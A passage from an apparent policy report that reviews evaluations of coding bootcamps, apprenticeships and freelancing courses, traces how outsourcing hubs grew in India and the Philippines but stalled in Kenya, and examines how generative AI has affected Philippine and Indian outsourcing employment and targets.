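Both arguments can be right because they concern different skills. AI makes knowing the procedures less valuable, but as people hand more tasks to it, they have more need to know when to distrust an answer or a caller asking for bank details. A sensible basic course would now spend less time on software menus and more on fraud, privacy and checking answers.

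However, higher value in daily life need not mean higher pay. If voice assistants let almost everyone fill in a form or send a document, employers have no reason to pay extra for someone who can. Trainees would get easier access to services, which is a good reason to fund a cheap course, but that doesn't suggest the course would lead to better jobs.

Governments could find out fairly cheaply how much teaching people still need. They could randomly assign some villages a short course, some a voice assistant and some both, then check a year later who can claim a benefit or spot a fraudulent message without help.

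## Bootcamps, apprenticeships and other job training

A course that leads to a technical job takes months and can cost thousands of dollars, so it has to change a trainee's working life to be worth the money. Freund and colleagues report that about 66,000 people graduated from bootcamps worldwide in 2023 and that the average course cost $14,000. Their review includes nine rigorous evaluations, five of bootcamps and four of other courses.

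Most of these studies compared people who were offered a place with similar people who were not. An effect of 2 percentage points means that two more people got that kind of job for every 100 offered a place, some of whom never attended.

| Programme | Trained | Cost per person | Finished | Last follow-up | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medellín, Colombia | 2016 | $2,000 | 90% of starters | 6–7 months | None significant |
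| Argentina and Colombia, women | 2019 | $1,215 and $815 | 85% of starters | 2–5 months | Coding jobs +6.7 points, all jobs −7.2 |
| Peru, online bootcamp | 2022–23 | $1,300 | 60% of those offered a place | 9 months | Skilled formal jobs +1.5 points, all formal jobs unchanged |
| Chile | During the pandemic | $1,420 | Half of starters | 1 year | Formal jobs +8 points at six months, gone at a year outside the capital region |
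| Haiti | By 2023 | $6,000 | All | 1 year | Employment +34 points, income +150% |
| Make IT Work, Netherlands | 2015–18 | €7,000 | – | 3 years from the start | Pay +€500 a month |
| LaunchCode, United States | By 2020 | $7,500 | – | 4 years from the start | Large income gain, technical jobs unchanged |
| Nigeria | Before 2017 | $600 | 54% attended at least once | 2 years | ICT jobs +1.7 points, employment and income unchanged |
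| Peru, Cisco course | 2021 | – | 66% | Up to 3 years | Skilled formal jobs +1.2 points, all formal jobs +0.5 |

### The five bootcamps

The World Bank's pilot in Medellín taught web programming, mainly in Ruby on Rails and JavaScript, for 12 weeks in 2016. Most of the students came from poorer households and had no job. For *Coding Bootcamps for Youth Employment*, Mulas, Paradi-Guilford and colleagues chose students by lottery from 417 eligible applicants, but 140 people turned down their places, some because the classroom was too far away or the notice too short. The researchers filled the empty places from the comparison group, which weakened the comparison because people who accept at short notice may be unusually keen or have unusually little else to do. Thieves robbed several students in the first weeks, and the city had to arrange police escorts to the nearest station.

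Six to seven months later, the trainees were no more likely than the comparison group to have a job. But with answers from 239 people, the researchers could have detected only a change in employment of about 13 percentage points or more. They would have needed more than 1,100 people to detect the 6-point effect assumed in the earlier worked example. Their tables also give identical estimates, to the last digit, for starting a business and getting a high-quality job, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

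Aramburu (2020), in *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment*, registered a larger trial with 803 women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá. Half, chosen at random, could take a part-time course in 2019 with a scholarship for 60 to 80 percent of the fee. A few months after the course, these women were 6.7 percentage points more likely than the others to have a job that involved coding, a 28 percent rise from a base of about 24 percent. They were also 7.2 percentage points less likely to have any job, and earned no more on average.

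Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak (2021), in the follow-up paper, interpret this as an improvement in job quality, because technology jobs more often came with flexible hours and work from home. They add that the trainees coped better with the first months of the pandemic. This interpretation is fair for the women who moved into technology, but it hardly applies to those who ended up without work. Most of the women already had a job and a college education when they applied, so they had something to lose. About a third of the comparison group joined another bootcamp, so the estimates probably understate both the gain in coding jobs and the loss in employment.

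Peru's labour ministry offered unemployed people free online bootcamps, with about 400 hours of teaching in web programming, app and game development, data analysis or digital marketing. The researchers assigned 1,000 places by lot and kept 665 applicants as a comparison group, according to *Tackling Youth Employment through Digital Skills Bootcamps* (2024), an entry in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry. If every place cost $1,300, the ministry spent $1.3 million for about 15 extra skilled formal jobs, or roughly $87,000 each. Even if it paid only for the 60 percent who finished, each extra job cost $52,000. Payroll records miss informal work, which is common in Peru, so the researchers also surveyed participants by phone two years later.

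Freund and colleagues report that Chile's bootcamp raised the chance of a formal job by about 8 percentage points and more than doubled formal earnings within six months of the first class. The evaluation relied partly on comparing applicants who just made the selection cut-off with those who just missed it. A year after the programme, the gains remained only around Santiago, probably because most technology employers are there. The six-month results alone would have given the government good reason to expand the course across the country.

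The Haitian bootcamp had by far the largest effects. Young adults studied data analysis for 16 weeks and then interned at companies for five months. About a year later, they earned about $171 a month more than the comparison group. By the payoff formula, that gain would repay a $6,000 course if it shrank by less than about 29 percent a year. The evaluators estimated an annual return of 10 to 16 percent. However, graduates were 39 percentage points less likely to be in formal education, and both the monthly gain and the formula leave out what further study might have earned them.

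The Haitian group was small and the evaluators didn't choose it at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Freund and Novella, two of the three reviewers, also worked on this evaluation, which the Inter-American Development Bank financed. But they also worked on the Peruvian studies, whose results were much less favourable. Even half the estimated employment effect in Haiti would be twice Chile's peak effect.

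### Courses with an employer attached

The Dutch programme Make IT Work required a firm's written promise of an internship before a trainee could start. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and had to pass an aptitude test. They then had a few hours at an "employers' market" to find a company that would take them. Trainees spent six months in full-time classes, then worked four days a week for pay for another six months. The hiring firm paid €6,000 of the €7,000 cost and the trainee paid the rest.

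Freund and colleagues wrongly call the evaluation a randomised trial. Vooren, Haelermans and colleagues (2022), in *Make IT Work*, matched the 250 people who started with similar people among the 1,141 who passed the test but did not start. Many of the 1,141 had failed to find a firm. Matching can allow for differences in age or test scores, but not for whatever made a manager prefer one candidate to another. Some of the extra €500 a month may therefore reflect the kind of people employers picked.

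Even taken at face value, the annual return was only 2.5 percent, compared with about 8 percent for ordinary education in the Netherlands. An extra €500 a month would cover the fee in 14 months, so the low return presumably reflects the pay trainees gave up while studying and cautious assumptions about how long the gain lasts. Trainees earned less than the comparison group for up to nine months.

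LaunchCode, an American nonprofit, combines 20 weeks of evening classes with a paid apprenticeship of three months to a year. Part of what employers pay for apprentices covers the teaching, so students pay nothing. *Disaggregating the Effects of STEM Education and Apprenticeships on Economic Mobility* (Jabbari, Chun and colleagues) surveyed applicants and estimated that a place on the programme raised earnings by $9,296 after a year and the chance of a technical job by about 22 percentage points. *Technology Apprenticeships and Labor Market Outcomes* (Jabbari, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) then used a credit bureau's records to follow applicants for four years. The income gains were still large, but a place no longer measurably affected whether people worked in technology.

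Both studies use entrance exam scores to separate the effect of admission from that of ambition, since applicants with higher scores were more likely to be admitted. This works only if the scores don't predict later pay in other ways, and scores on an exam in critical thinking and problem-solving very likely do. The studies therefore probably overestimate the income gains.

People who finished both the course and the apprenticeship gained nearly twice as much income as those who finished only the course. In Brookings' *Apprenticeships increase employment, earnings, and optimism in the technology sector*, the LaunchCode researchers conclude that courses alone will not bring widespread social mobility. Here too, employers may have chosen apprentices who would have done well anyway.

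A trial in Nairobi avoids much of this problem. Atkin and co-authors, whose work Freund and colleagues review, offered young people a 50-hour course in digital office work. They also told a randomly chosen subset that they would be referred to Sama, a local firm that does digital projects for clients such as Google and Walmart. About half of the referred group got a job there. Over the next two and a half years, the referred group earned about $45 a month more than a comparison group that had neither the course nor the referral, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Those who had only the course did slightly worse than the comparison group at first, then caught up but did no better.

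The job made the difference, since the same course failed without the referral. The scheme may not have created jobs, because Sama might have hired other people in Nairobi instead. But the result shows why teaching alone may achieve little. IPA (2026), a research nonprofit that runs randomised trials, lists five barriers that digital programmes for women try to address: a shortage of digital skills, weak business skills, limited networks, the difficulty of searching for jobs, and constraints on time and travel. An internship gets around several of these. In Haiti, three-quarters of employed graduates were still with the company where they had interned.

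Contact with employers helps much less than a promise of work. The Medellín provider shared a building with many of the city's IT companies, and its students presented their websites to more than 400 people, including possible employers, but this produced no detectable gain. However, the three programmes in the table that included paid work or internships also cost $6,000 or more a person, while the other bootcamps cost $2,000 or less. The Dutch programme also admitted only graduates. Freund and colleagues note that no evaluation has tested whether spending more gets better results. The Nairobi course was short, which is some reason to credit the job rather than the budget.

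### Better jobs for people who would have worked anyway

Most of the other programmes changed the kind of work people did without getting more of them into work. *The Role of Skills and Gender Norms in Sector Switches* (Croke, Goldstein and Holla, 2023) reports a trial of one such programme in five Nigerian cities. According to Holla, the World Bank was helping to start an outsourcing industry in Nigeria, and trainers taught recent university graduates for 85 hours using standards and curricula developed in India. Two years later, about 8 percent of those offered training worked in the sector, compared with 6.4 percent of the others. The two groups had the same average income.

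An earlier version of the study, *Can job training decrease women's self-defeating biases?* (Croke, Goldstein and Holla, 2017), reports that some women began with an implicit bias against linking women with professional work. The course was more than three times as likely to move these women into the sector as it was to move unbiased women. That may matter for equality at work, but because the switch left incomes unchanged, it does not help recover the course's cost of $600 per person.

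The Cisco course in Peru taught networking, Python or IT support online for 70 hours. *Online Digital Skills Training and Labor Market Outcomes* (Freund, 2024) covers about 4,800 registered participants, enough to detect very small effects. The roughly 2,350 people offered a place gained about 28 skilled formal jobs but only 12 formal jobs of any kind, so most of the skilled jobs went to people who would have had a formal job anyway. About five of the jobs were entry-level ones in technology. The 400-hour Peruvian bootcamp raised skilled formal employment by hardly more than this course did.

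One explanation for the lack of extra employment is that graduates turn down available work while they wait for technology jobs. The fall in employment among the women in Argentina and Colombia fits this, and so do the early losses of the Nairobi trainees who had no referral. Waiting can be worthwhile if the better job eventually comes, but it is riskier if employers use AI for junior work, because that job may no longer exist.

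### How many people finish

Published completion rates are hard to compare because programmes measure them from different stages of admission. Medellín's 90 percent refers to the 120 people who started. Another 140 declined a place, so about 42 percent of those offered one finished. In Argentina and Colombia, the 85 percent falls to 60 percent when people who declined are included. In Chile, 45 percent of shortlisted applicants enrolled and half of those finished, which is between a fifth and a quarter of the shortlist. A government that budgets for 1,000 graduates needs to know which group a provider's completion rate is based on.

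Huang, Palmer and colleagues found that lack of time and difficult material were the two largest barriers to finishing for LaunchCode students, and that having a mentor helped. Students who finished were more likely to have applied because the subject interested them, while dropouts put more weight on higher pay, better benefits and stability. Advertising a course mainly by the salary it could lead to may therefore attract people who won't complete it.

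Open online courses lose far more students. During the pandemic, Costa Rica gave affected workers free access to Coursera courses, on subjects chosen in consultation with big employers. Only 10 percent of those offered access completed a course, and a personal phone call worked no better than an email reminder. Two years later, the offer had made no difference to jobs or earnings, though more people had gone on to further education. In a similar Colombian scheme, 6 percent completed a course. Those who did were more likely to have formal jobs, but this may be because people who finish an online course alone are probably more determined than most.

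Live classes retain students much better than recorded ones. When researchers offered small-business owners in Mexico and Guatemala live classes over Zoom, 61 percent attended every session, while only 7 percent of another group completed recorded modules. The Zoom classes cost $50 a person, compared with $62 for classes in person, so going online saved little. The teacher was the main expense, and AI tutors might reduce it if students are willing to attend their lessons.

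### Freelancing courses

Freelancing courses teach people to win work from clients on websites such as Upwork. Graduates can look for work even where local employers are scarce, but they compete with freelancers worldwide. Only about 10 percent of registered online freelancers in Latin America have ever found a job through a platform.

In El Salvador, a 12-week online course cost about $700 a person, $550 of it for personal tutors. Only 16 percent completed it, so the programme spent more than $4,000 for each person who finished. A year later, those offered the course had sent out four times as many proposals as the comparison group and were more likely to have won at least one contract. Their income had not risen, possibly because of poor ratings on their first jobs. A smaller course in Haiti also led to more contracts but no gain in employment or income.

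A Bangladeshi course did better by teaching both a marketable skill and how to sell it. Women studied graphic design, digital marketing and web research for 200 hours, then spent two months with a mentor who helped them with their first assignments. A year later they were 10 percentage points more likely to have work and earned about $27 a month more. The course cost $410 per woman, which the extra earnings would cover even if they shrank by 70 percent a year, ignoring the value of the women's time.

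But the women trained during the pandemic, and AI can now produce simple graphics and do web research for almost nothing. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance commissions, the best model matches or beats the human professional on about one job in six. A new course in the same skills would have to teach the kinds of commission that AI still gets wrong, and there are fewer of these as AI improves.

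### Trained before AI could code

All nine groups in the table trained before AI could do a beginner's programming work on its own. The Peruvian online bootcamp came closest to that period, since ChatGPT appeared six weeks after its first classes. Its graduates looked for work in 2023, when employers were also cutting back after the pandemic hiring boom, so the disappointing results can't be attributed to AI. Students in Medellín learned Ruby on Rails. One of Anthropic's models now completes most real tasks in that framework for about $1.20 each, an alternative that firms hiring junior Rails developers in 2016 didn't have.

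In early trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics company, programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, completed about 26 percent more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. If AI makes beginners more productive, firms could want more of them. But these trials covered people who already had jobs, and the tool needed a programmer to run it. Newer models can finish a small task without one, so firms may no longer need beginners.

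The evidence is also limited because researchers tracked trainees for more than two years in only three of the nine programmes, and early gains can fade. In *The long-term effect of a job training programme for youths in Peru*, a ten-year study of the general job training scheme Projoven, Novella, Diaz and Rosas-Shady (2025) found early gains in formal employment and pay that quickly disappeared. The Colombian youth programme mentioned earlier, however, kept its gains for up to a decade. Nobody has followed a randomly chosen group of trainees on digital courses for long enough to know which pattern is typical.

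### Can short courses change fast enough?

Freund and colleagues accept that AI may reduce the number of junior programming jobs. But they argue that bootcamps are modular and can change their content faster than schools or universities, so governments should treat them as a flexible way to teach whatever employers need next. They expect AI to assist with many beginners' tasks rather than replace beginners, and demand to grow in data, machine learning and software development.

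Providers can change what they teach. Laboratoria, a Latin American bootcamp, began by teaching women to code and now also teaches AI literacy and adaptability, according to Laboratoria's *A new path forward for women's economic opportunity in Latin America*. The bootcamp advertises a 73 percent employment rate and a threefold rise in salary. Without a comparison group, those figures can't show how much the training contributed, or whether the new content works as well as the old.

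Updating a course quickly helps only if the provider knows what to teach instead. In Peru, some of the bootcamp's courses raised formal employment and income while others lowered them, and the reviewers think weak demand for some of the skills was the likely reason. All of these were short courses from local providers, a format that is supposed to adapt. Mulas and colleagues describe bootcamp curricula as "continuously adapting" to industry, yet they list a mismatch with employers' needs among the possible reasons why Medellín's trainees gained nothing.

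A new syllabus also doesn't help last year's graduates, who have to update their skills themselves. That is easier for someone already in a technical job, which is another reason to value a job placement over an up-to-date course. A new syllabus can't help much either if firms want fewer beginners of every kind.

Frequent change also makes evaluation harder. The Peruvian bootcamp ended in February 2023, and its two-year survey could not begin until about 2025. By then, a provider that updated its course every year would have replaced the content twice. A government could still test the parts that stay the same, such as the internship or how the provider selects students. A rule like the Dutch one, which requires an employer's promise before each trainee starts, gives faster feedback than an evaluation. If firms lose interest in a skill, the next class shrinks before anyone has paid to teach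 it.

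## How outsourcing hubs created jobs, and where they did not

Outsourcing hubs grew where employers came first. In India and the Philippines, foreign companies wanted office work done, local centres hired people, and schooling and training grew in response. Kenya prepared for foreign clients, but far fewer came than it had planned for.

### Why office work moved abroad

Offshoring grew out of outsourcing within rich countries. According to *The Domestic Turn* (Mann and Graham, 2015), companies under pressure to cut costs broke office work into standard tasks and handed them to contractors, at first in lower-wage regions of the same country. By the early 2000s they could send the tasks to another continent.

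Cheap telecoms made outsourcing hubs possible. *Do Call Centers Promote School Enrollment?* (Oster and Millett, 2010) reports that the industry employed only about 5,000 people worldwide in 1986 and stayed small until investors laid fibre-optic cables across the oceans in the late 1990s. Euromoney's *Philippines tries to match promises with delivery* cites a broker's estimate that labour and telecoms made up about 90 percent of an outsourcing firm's operating costs. Once calls were cheap everywhere, clients choosing between locations mostly compared wages.

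The wage gap could benefit both employers and workers. The IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, the industry's trade body, says in *The Big PH IT-BPM Leap* that moving work to the Philippines saves more than 70 percent of what it costs in the US or Europe. Yet the jobs pay well by local standards. Jensen (2012), in *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?*, reports that a beginner in India in 2003 could earn $110 to $220 a month, about twice what people with similar schooling earned in other work.

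The workers also have to understand the clients and their customers, which is why former British and American colonies had an advantage. A hub needs enough educated workers too. Indian centres typically wanted people with 10 or 12 years of schooling, and Philippine colleges produce about 850,000 graduates a year.

When centres start hiring, families see that schooling and English lead to better-paid work, and many pay for both themselves. A government can then pay for whatever training is still missing, as the Philippines did with its near-hire courses. Nigeria instead trained graduates before it had much of an industry, and the course described in the last section moved very few of them into the sector.

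### India and the Philippines

Outsourcing-related businesses in India employed about 56,000 people in 1991 and 2.3 million in 2010. India had opened its telecoms sector to foreign investors, and the outsourcing industry grew by 30 to 40 percent a year between 2000 and 2008. Indian companies led this growth. They had contacts among the many Indians who had studied and worked in the US, and Indian software firms had already won American clients. IBPAP estimates that by 2022 India had 38 to 40 percent of the world's 9.0 to 9.5 million offshore workers, which implies roughly 3.5 million people.

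The Philippines started later and relied on foreign companies. In the early 2000s its trade secretary, Mar Roxas, promoted the country to American firms. PeopleSupport moved its operations to Manila in 2001 and Convergys opened a contact centre there in 2003, according to the Inquirer's *Timeline*. The government also offered tax breaks in special economic zones. By 2010 the Philippines had overtaken India in call centres, with about 350,000 workers to India's 330,000. Foreigners owned 97.6 percent of the industry's equity that year, according to the central bank's *Results of the 2010 Survey of Information Technology-Business Process Outsourcing (IT-BPO) Services*.

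The table shows how the Philippine IT-BPM (information technology and business process management) industry grew over 18 years, and what it hoped for next. The first two rows come from the central bank, those for 2016 and 2022 from IBPAP's *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), and the last from IBPAP's 2022 roadmap.

| Year | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 94,000 | $1.3 billion | $14,000 |
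| 2010 | 536,000 | $10.1 billion | $18,800 |
| 2016 | 1.15 million | $22.9 billion | $19,900 |
| 2022 | 1.57 million | $32.5 billion | $20,700 |
| 2028 (target) | 2.5 million | $59 billion | $23,600 |

The 2028 target was the most optimistic of three scenarios that IBPAP published with the consultancy Everest Group in September 2022. The middle scenario projected 2.1 million workers and $48.4 billion in revenue, and the lowest projected 1.8 million and $38.5 billion. To reach 2.5 million workers, the industry would have had to grow its workforce by about 8 percent a year, compared with 5 percent a year over the previous six years.

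Training mostly followed this growth. Kashiwabara (2026), a Japanese-language brief for the Institute of Developing Economies, reports that IBPAP has drawn up a strategy for each presidential term since 2010. The first covered how to attract contact centres and find staff for them. Joint training by companies, government and colleges got going only in 2024–25, when the industry already had about 1.8 million workers.

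### What the jobs did to schooling

Jensen tested whether demand for workers was enough to change what families invested in. He hired recruiters from Delhi and sent them to 80 randomly chosen villages, 50 to 150 kilometres from the city, that recruiters normally considered too far away or too small to visit. Another 80 villages got no visits. Starting in December 2003, the recruiters held one four-to-six-hour session a year for three years, where they described the jobs, explained how to apply and ran practice interviews. They also helped individual women between visits. They did not teach computing or English, and they told the women that they could not guarantee anyone a job.

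After three years, women aged 18 to 24 in the visited villages were 4.6 percentage points more likely to work in outsourcing, a sector that employed almost nobody in the other villages. About 28 percent of women that age had enough schooling to qualify, so roughly one qualified woman in six got an outsourcing job because of the visits. The share doing any paid work away from home rose 2.4 points, from 21 percent, so nearly half of the new outsourcing workers would have had other jobs without the visits.

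The share of women paying for private courses, in subjects such as computing and English, was 0.5 percent in the comparison villages and 2.8 percentage points higher in the visited ones. School enrolment among girls aged 6 to 17 was 76 percent in the comparison villages and 5 points higher in the visited ones, though most of these girls were too young for the jobs on offer. Young women were also about 5 points less likely to have married and 6 points less likely to have had a child. The recruiters did not help boys and men, and nothing changed for them.

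The lottery makes this strong evidence that demand alone can draw people into training. But Jensen warns against applying the result to all of rural India, since these villages were larger and closer to a major city than most. The recruiters put women forward for jobs that already existed. Innovations for Poverty Action's *See Tomorrow's Jobs, Invest in Girls Today* notes that such services do not create jobs, so some of the women probably displaced applicants in the city. The industry was growing by a third each year, so those applicants could soon find another opening.

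Families also responded when a centre simply opened nearby. Oster and Steinberg (2013), in *Do IT service centers promote school enrollment?*, followed primary schools in southern India, outside the main technology cities, and found that a new centre raised enrolment by 5 percent at schools within a few kilometres. In the paper's 2010 version, enrolment rose by about 13 percent in English-language schools and did not change in the others, which is consistent with parents having outsourcing jobs in mind. Enrolment had not been rising before the centres arrived. But companies chose where to open centres, so this evidence is weaker than Jensen's.

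The typical call centre had 80 employees, but one could increase school enrolment by as many as 180 pupils, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Call centers inspire kids to stay in school* (2014). Most of those children could never have worked there, but their parents hoped they would find jobs in the industry years later. Families a few kilometres further away did not respond in the same way, probably because they hadn't heard about the jobs. Telling families about jobs costs far less than teaching a trade, but it misleads them if the jobs are gone by the time the children grow up.

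### Kenya

Kenya set out to copy the outsourcing industries of India and the Philippines. In 2007 the government's development plan, Vision 2030, named outsourcing as one of six pillars of economic growth. It called for a park with 7,500 workstations, targeted training, incentives for companies and a marketing campaign abroad. The industry was to create at least 20,000 direct jobs and add 10 billion shillings (about $114 million) to the economy.

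Kenya's plan to build an outsourcing industry looked reasonable at the time. Entrepreneurs had already started call centres with 100 to 500 workers and almost entirely foreign clients, and one of these centres, KenCall, won an international industry award in 2008. The consultancy McKinsey advised the government that Kenya could compete in customer service because it had plenty of graduates with neutral English accents. The obvious obstacle was the internet connection, because East Africa still relied on satellites. The same bandwidth could cost a Kenyan firm $1,700 a month and an Indian or Philippine firm $250.

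Kenya's government backed an undersea cable and used about $920,000 of World Bank money, meant for putting public services online, to subsidise bandwidth until the cable arrived. Two cables came into service in 2009, a third in 2010 and a fourth in 2012. But internet prices fell less than firms had hoped, and the new links did not bring the expected contracts. Mann and Graham, who interviewed 49 managers and officials in 2012 and 2013, found that firms whose clients had been nearly all foreign in 2009 now put the foreign share at 20 to 40 percent, and that other firms had closed. ITWeb's *Kenya's outsourcing tech sector experiences dramatic slump* (2012) also reported that firms were turning to Kenyan banks, phone companies and government offices for work.

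Managers said many firms were too small to attract clients. One had eight people working by day and four by night, and heard from larger Kenyan companies that they had 100 on each shift. A client wants a supplier that can grow with it, but a small firm cannot hire until it has the client. New managers also struggled to price work. They signed contracts that paid only for completed sales, sometimes passed on by an Indian firm, and could not make a profit on them.

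The bandwidth subsidy made this worse. The head of the government's ICT Board said in 2009 that many applicants were new businesses that didn't understand the industry. When such firms failed, foreign clients became warier of all Kenyan companies, including the better ones.

Kenyan managers also found that contracts depended on relationships with clients. Indian and American outsourcing companies had offices near their clients and had built trust with them over years, and they chose which work to pass on to Kenyan subcontractors. Several of the managers wanted the big Indian companies to open centres in Nairobi, even as competitors, because they thought a well-known name would reassure other clients.

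The government also changed course. Bitange Ndemo, the former permanent secretary for information, said it was pointless to keep marketing Kenya abroad when there was enough work at home. Domestic work kept some firms alive and gave them experience to show foreign clients. But a bank that hands its customer calls to a contractor may only be moving existing jobs, often to less secure terms.

Outsourcing can make services appear to grow without creating jobs. Mann and Graham cite the economist Fiona Tregenna, who argued in 2012 that outsourcing of low-skilled work accounted for much of the apparent rise in South African services. When a factory contracts out its cleaning, statisticians count the cleaners under services instead of manufacturing.

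### What separated the hubs that grew

Kenya had English-speaking graduates and, after 2009, undersea internet cables. All three countries also offered incentives, which mostly helped the companies that received them. A manager at one of Kenya's largest firms estimated that about 70 countries were competing for the same work, so multinationals could often ask for about £10,000 per job to locate in one of them.

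Timing explains the difference better, but not completely. India entered as the internet boom made remote work affordable, while Kenya entered just as the 2008 recession hit and American politicians were attacking companies that sent jobs overseas. But the Philippines was also late, and it still overtook India in call centres because the multinationals that opened centres in Manila brought their clients with them. Indian firms had relationships in the US. Most Kenyan firms had neither advantage, so they had no easy way to reach the size that clients wanted.

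Three countries are too few to cleanly separate the effects of clients, timing, scale and management. Managers who lost contracts also have reasons to blame the recession or powerful competitors rather than themselves. Even so, more training would not have solved the problems they described. McKinsey had counted graduates among Kenya's strengths, and firms lost trained staff when they didn't have enough work for them.

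### Can services replace manufacturing?

Rich countries mostly grew rich by moving farm workers into factories, and economists disagree about whether exporting services can make poorer countries rich too. Mann and Graham cite Thomas Friedman's *The World Is Flat* and a 2007 paper by Rafiq Dossani and Martin Kenney among the optimists, who thought services might let a country skip industrialisation and still gain skills and capital. In 2020, Richard Baldwin and Rikard Forslid made a stronger version of this case, arguing that automation is reducing the number of jobs manufacturing can provide while digital technology makes services easier to trade, so more countries may develop as India did than as China did.

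Dani Rodrik, the best-known sceptic, showed in *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016) that developing countries are now losing factory jobs at much lower incomes than the early industrialisers did. He doubts that services can replace these jobs, because internationally traded services like IT and finance need educated workers, while factories could hire people straight from farms. David Held and co-authors had already warned in 1999 that global trade in services would favour skilled workers and weaken everyone else's bargaining power.

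The numbers mostly support Rodrik on jobs. In Jensen's villages, nearly three-quarters of young women had too little schooling for the work. The whole offshore industry employed fewer than 10 million people in 2022, over half of them in India and the Philippines. About a million people in Kenya turn 18 every year, according to Citizen Digital's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?*, so the 20,000 jobs in Vision 2030 would have employed about as many people as turn 18 there in a week. Even 1 percent of the world's offshore jobs would employ only about as many as turn 18 in a month.

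Outsourcing can also benefit many people who don't work in the centres. The industry employed only 3.8 percent of Philippine workers in 2024, but its revenue was equivalent to 8.2 percent of GDP, and only remittances brought in more foreign currency, according to AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. Office workers also spend their wages locally. IBPAP hoped that 1.1 million new outsourcing jobs would support another 2.7 million elsewhere, though that ratio is the industry's own and some of those people would have had work anyway. Together with the effect on girls' schooling in India, these benefits can make a hub well worth having even if it is no substitute for manufacturing. A ministry planning a training budget should still start from how many jobs the hub is likely to offer.

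### Weak points before generative AI

The successful hubs depended heavily on a few foreign markets. The US bought 80 percent of Philippine outsourcing exports in 2010, and North America bought about 70 percent in 2022. A smaller hub can depend on a handful of companies. A Kenyan who had worked at three outsourcing firms recalled that one of the country's biggest clients left in 2008 and that no client as large had come since.

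The Philippines also made little progress towards better-paid work. Call centres and other business services, such as accounting and payroll, had 88 percent of the industry's jobs in 2010 and about 89 percent in 2022. AMRO gives the same 89 percent for 2024 but labels it all contact centres, which makes the industry look narrower than it is. Software and IT work went from 9 percent to about 11 percent between 2010 and 2022. The categories don't match exactly, but revenue per worker also suggests little progress. It rose by only 10 percent over the same period, while US prices rose by about a third. The industry created a million jobs in that time by doing much more of the same kind of work.

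IBPAP's members blamed a shortage of people who could do complex jobs, graduates who weren't ready for work, and courses that didn't match what companies needed. More than 60 percent said their top priority was teaching new skills to their existing staff. The case for public training was much stronger than in Kenya in 2007, because the employers were already there and could say which skills they lacked. The same roadmap, published about two months before ChatGPT came out, predicted that automation would significantly reduce routine work and free people for more valuable tasks.

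## What AI has done to outsourced office work

Four years after publishing its growth plan, the Philippine outsourcing industry employs more people than ever, but it has given up on reaching 2.5 million jobs by 2028. India's exports of computer services have risen quickly, while its outsourcing firms advertise fewer entry-level jobs.

### Jobs and exports that kept growing

The Philippine outsourcing industry added about 80,000 jobs and $2 billion in revenue in 2025, reaching roughly 1.9 million workers and $40 billion, according to SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026*. Its workforce grew by about 4 percent, slightly less than the average of 5 percent a year between 2016 and 2022. Most of the new jobs were in contact centres and related services, the part of the industry that AI seemed most likely to shrink. These services added about 60,000 workers and reached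 1.68 million, as Quiambao (2026) reports in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*.

Foreign companies are still opening offices in the Philippines. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* lists a new Concentrix site in Quezon City that should create 4,000 jobs, and a plan by Omega Healthcare to double its Philippine staff to 5,000 by the end of 2026.

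Ohnsorge (2026), the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, reports in *Jobs, AI, and Trade* that India's exports of computer services were about 30 percent higher in the second quarter of 2025 than in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Development Asia (2026) describes a similar boom in the Philippines and Malaysia. The World Bank finds that employment in developing countries has risen in the sectors most exposed to AI, and that ChatGPT has displaced far more jobs in high-income countries than in poorer ones.

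Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is the reason offshore call centres are growing. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes his argument that companies buy more call-centre work as AI makes it cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient.

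Slok's main evidence is that unemployment fell in both the Philippines and India between 2021 and July 2026, but national unemployment is too broad a measure to reliably show job losses in outsourcing. The industry employs under 4 percent of Philippine workers, so if one in ten of those workers had lost their jobs and found nothing else, unemployment would have risen by only about 0.4 percentage points. The Philippine rate fell by about 4 points from its level in 2021, a pandemic year.

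The rising headcount is better evidence, but it cannot show what would have happened without AI. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan points out that firms can cut some jobs while adding others, and that they might have hired more people without automation.

### Lower targets in the Philippines

In July 2026, the industry's trade body, IBPAP (2026), replaced its 2028 targets with a range. Its old roadmap had three scenarios, so the old targets and the new range can be compared.

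| | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 1.89 million | $40.3 billion | $21,300 |
| 2028, old high scenario | 2.5 million | $59 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, old middle scenario | 2.1 million | $48.4 billion | $23,000 |
| 2028, old low scenario | 1.8 million | $38.5 billion | $21,400 |
| 2028, new high scenario | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, new low scenario | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion | $23,400 |

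The new high scenario is close to the old middle one, and the new low scenario has slightly more workers than the old low one. So IBPAP has mostly dropped its most optimistic forecast. Punongbayan calculates that the industry would have had to grow by 9.6 percent a year to reach 2.5 million workers, while reaching 2.14 million requires only about 4 percent a year, close to the 2025 rate.

In its new low scenario, IBPAP expects the industry to earn $4.8 billion more than in the old one, with almost the same number of people. Revenue would rise by 7 percent between 2025 and 2028 while the workforce shrank by 2 percent. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) notes that higher revenue may no longer bring more jobs.

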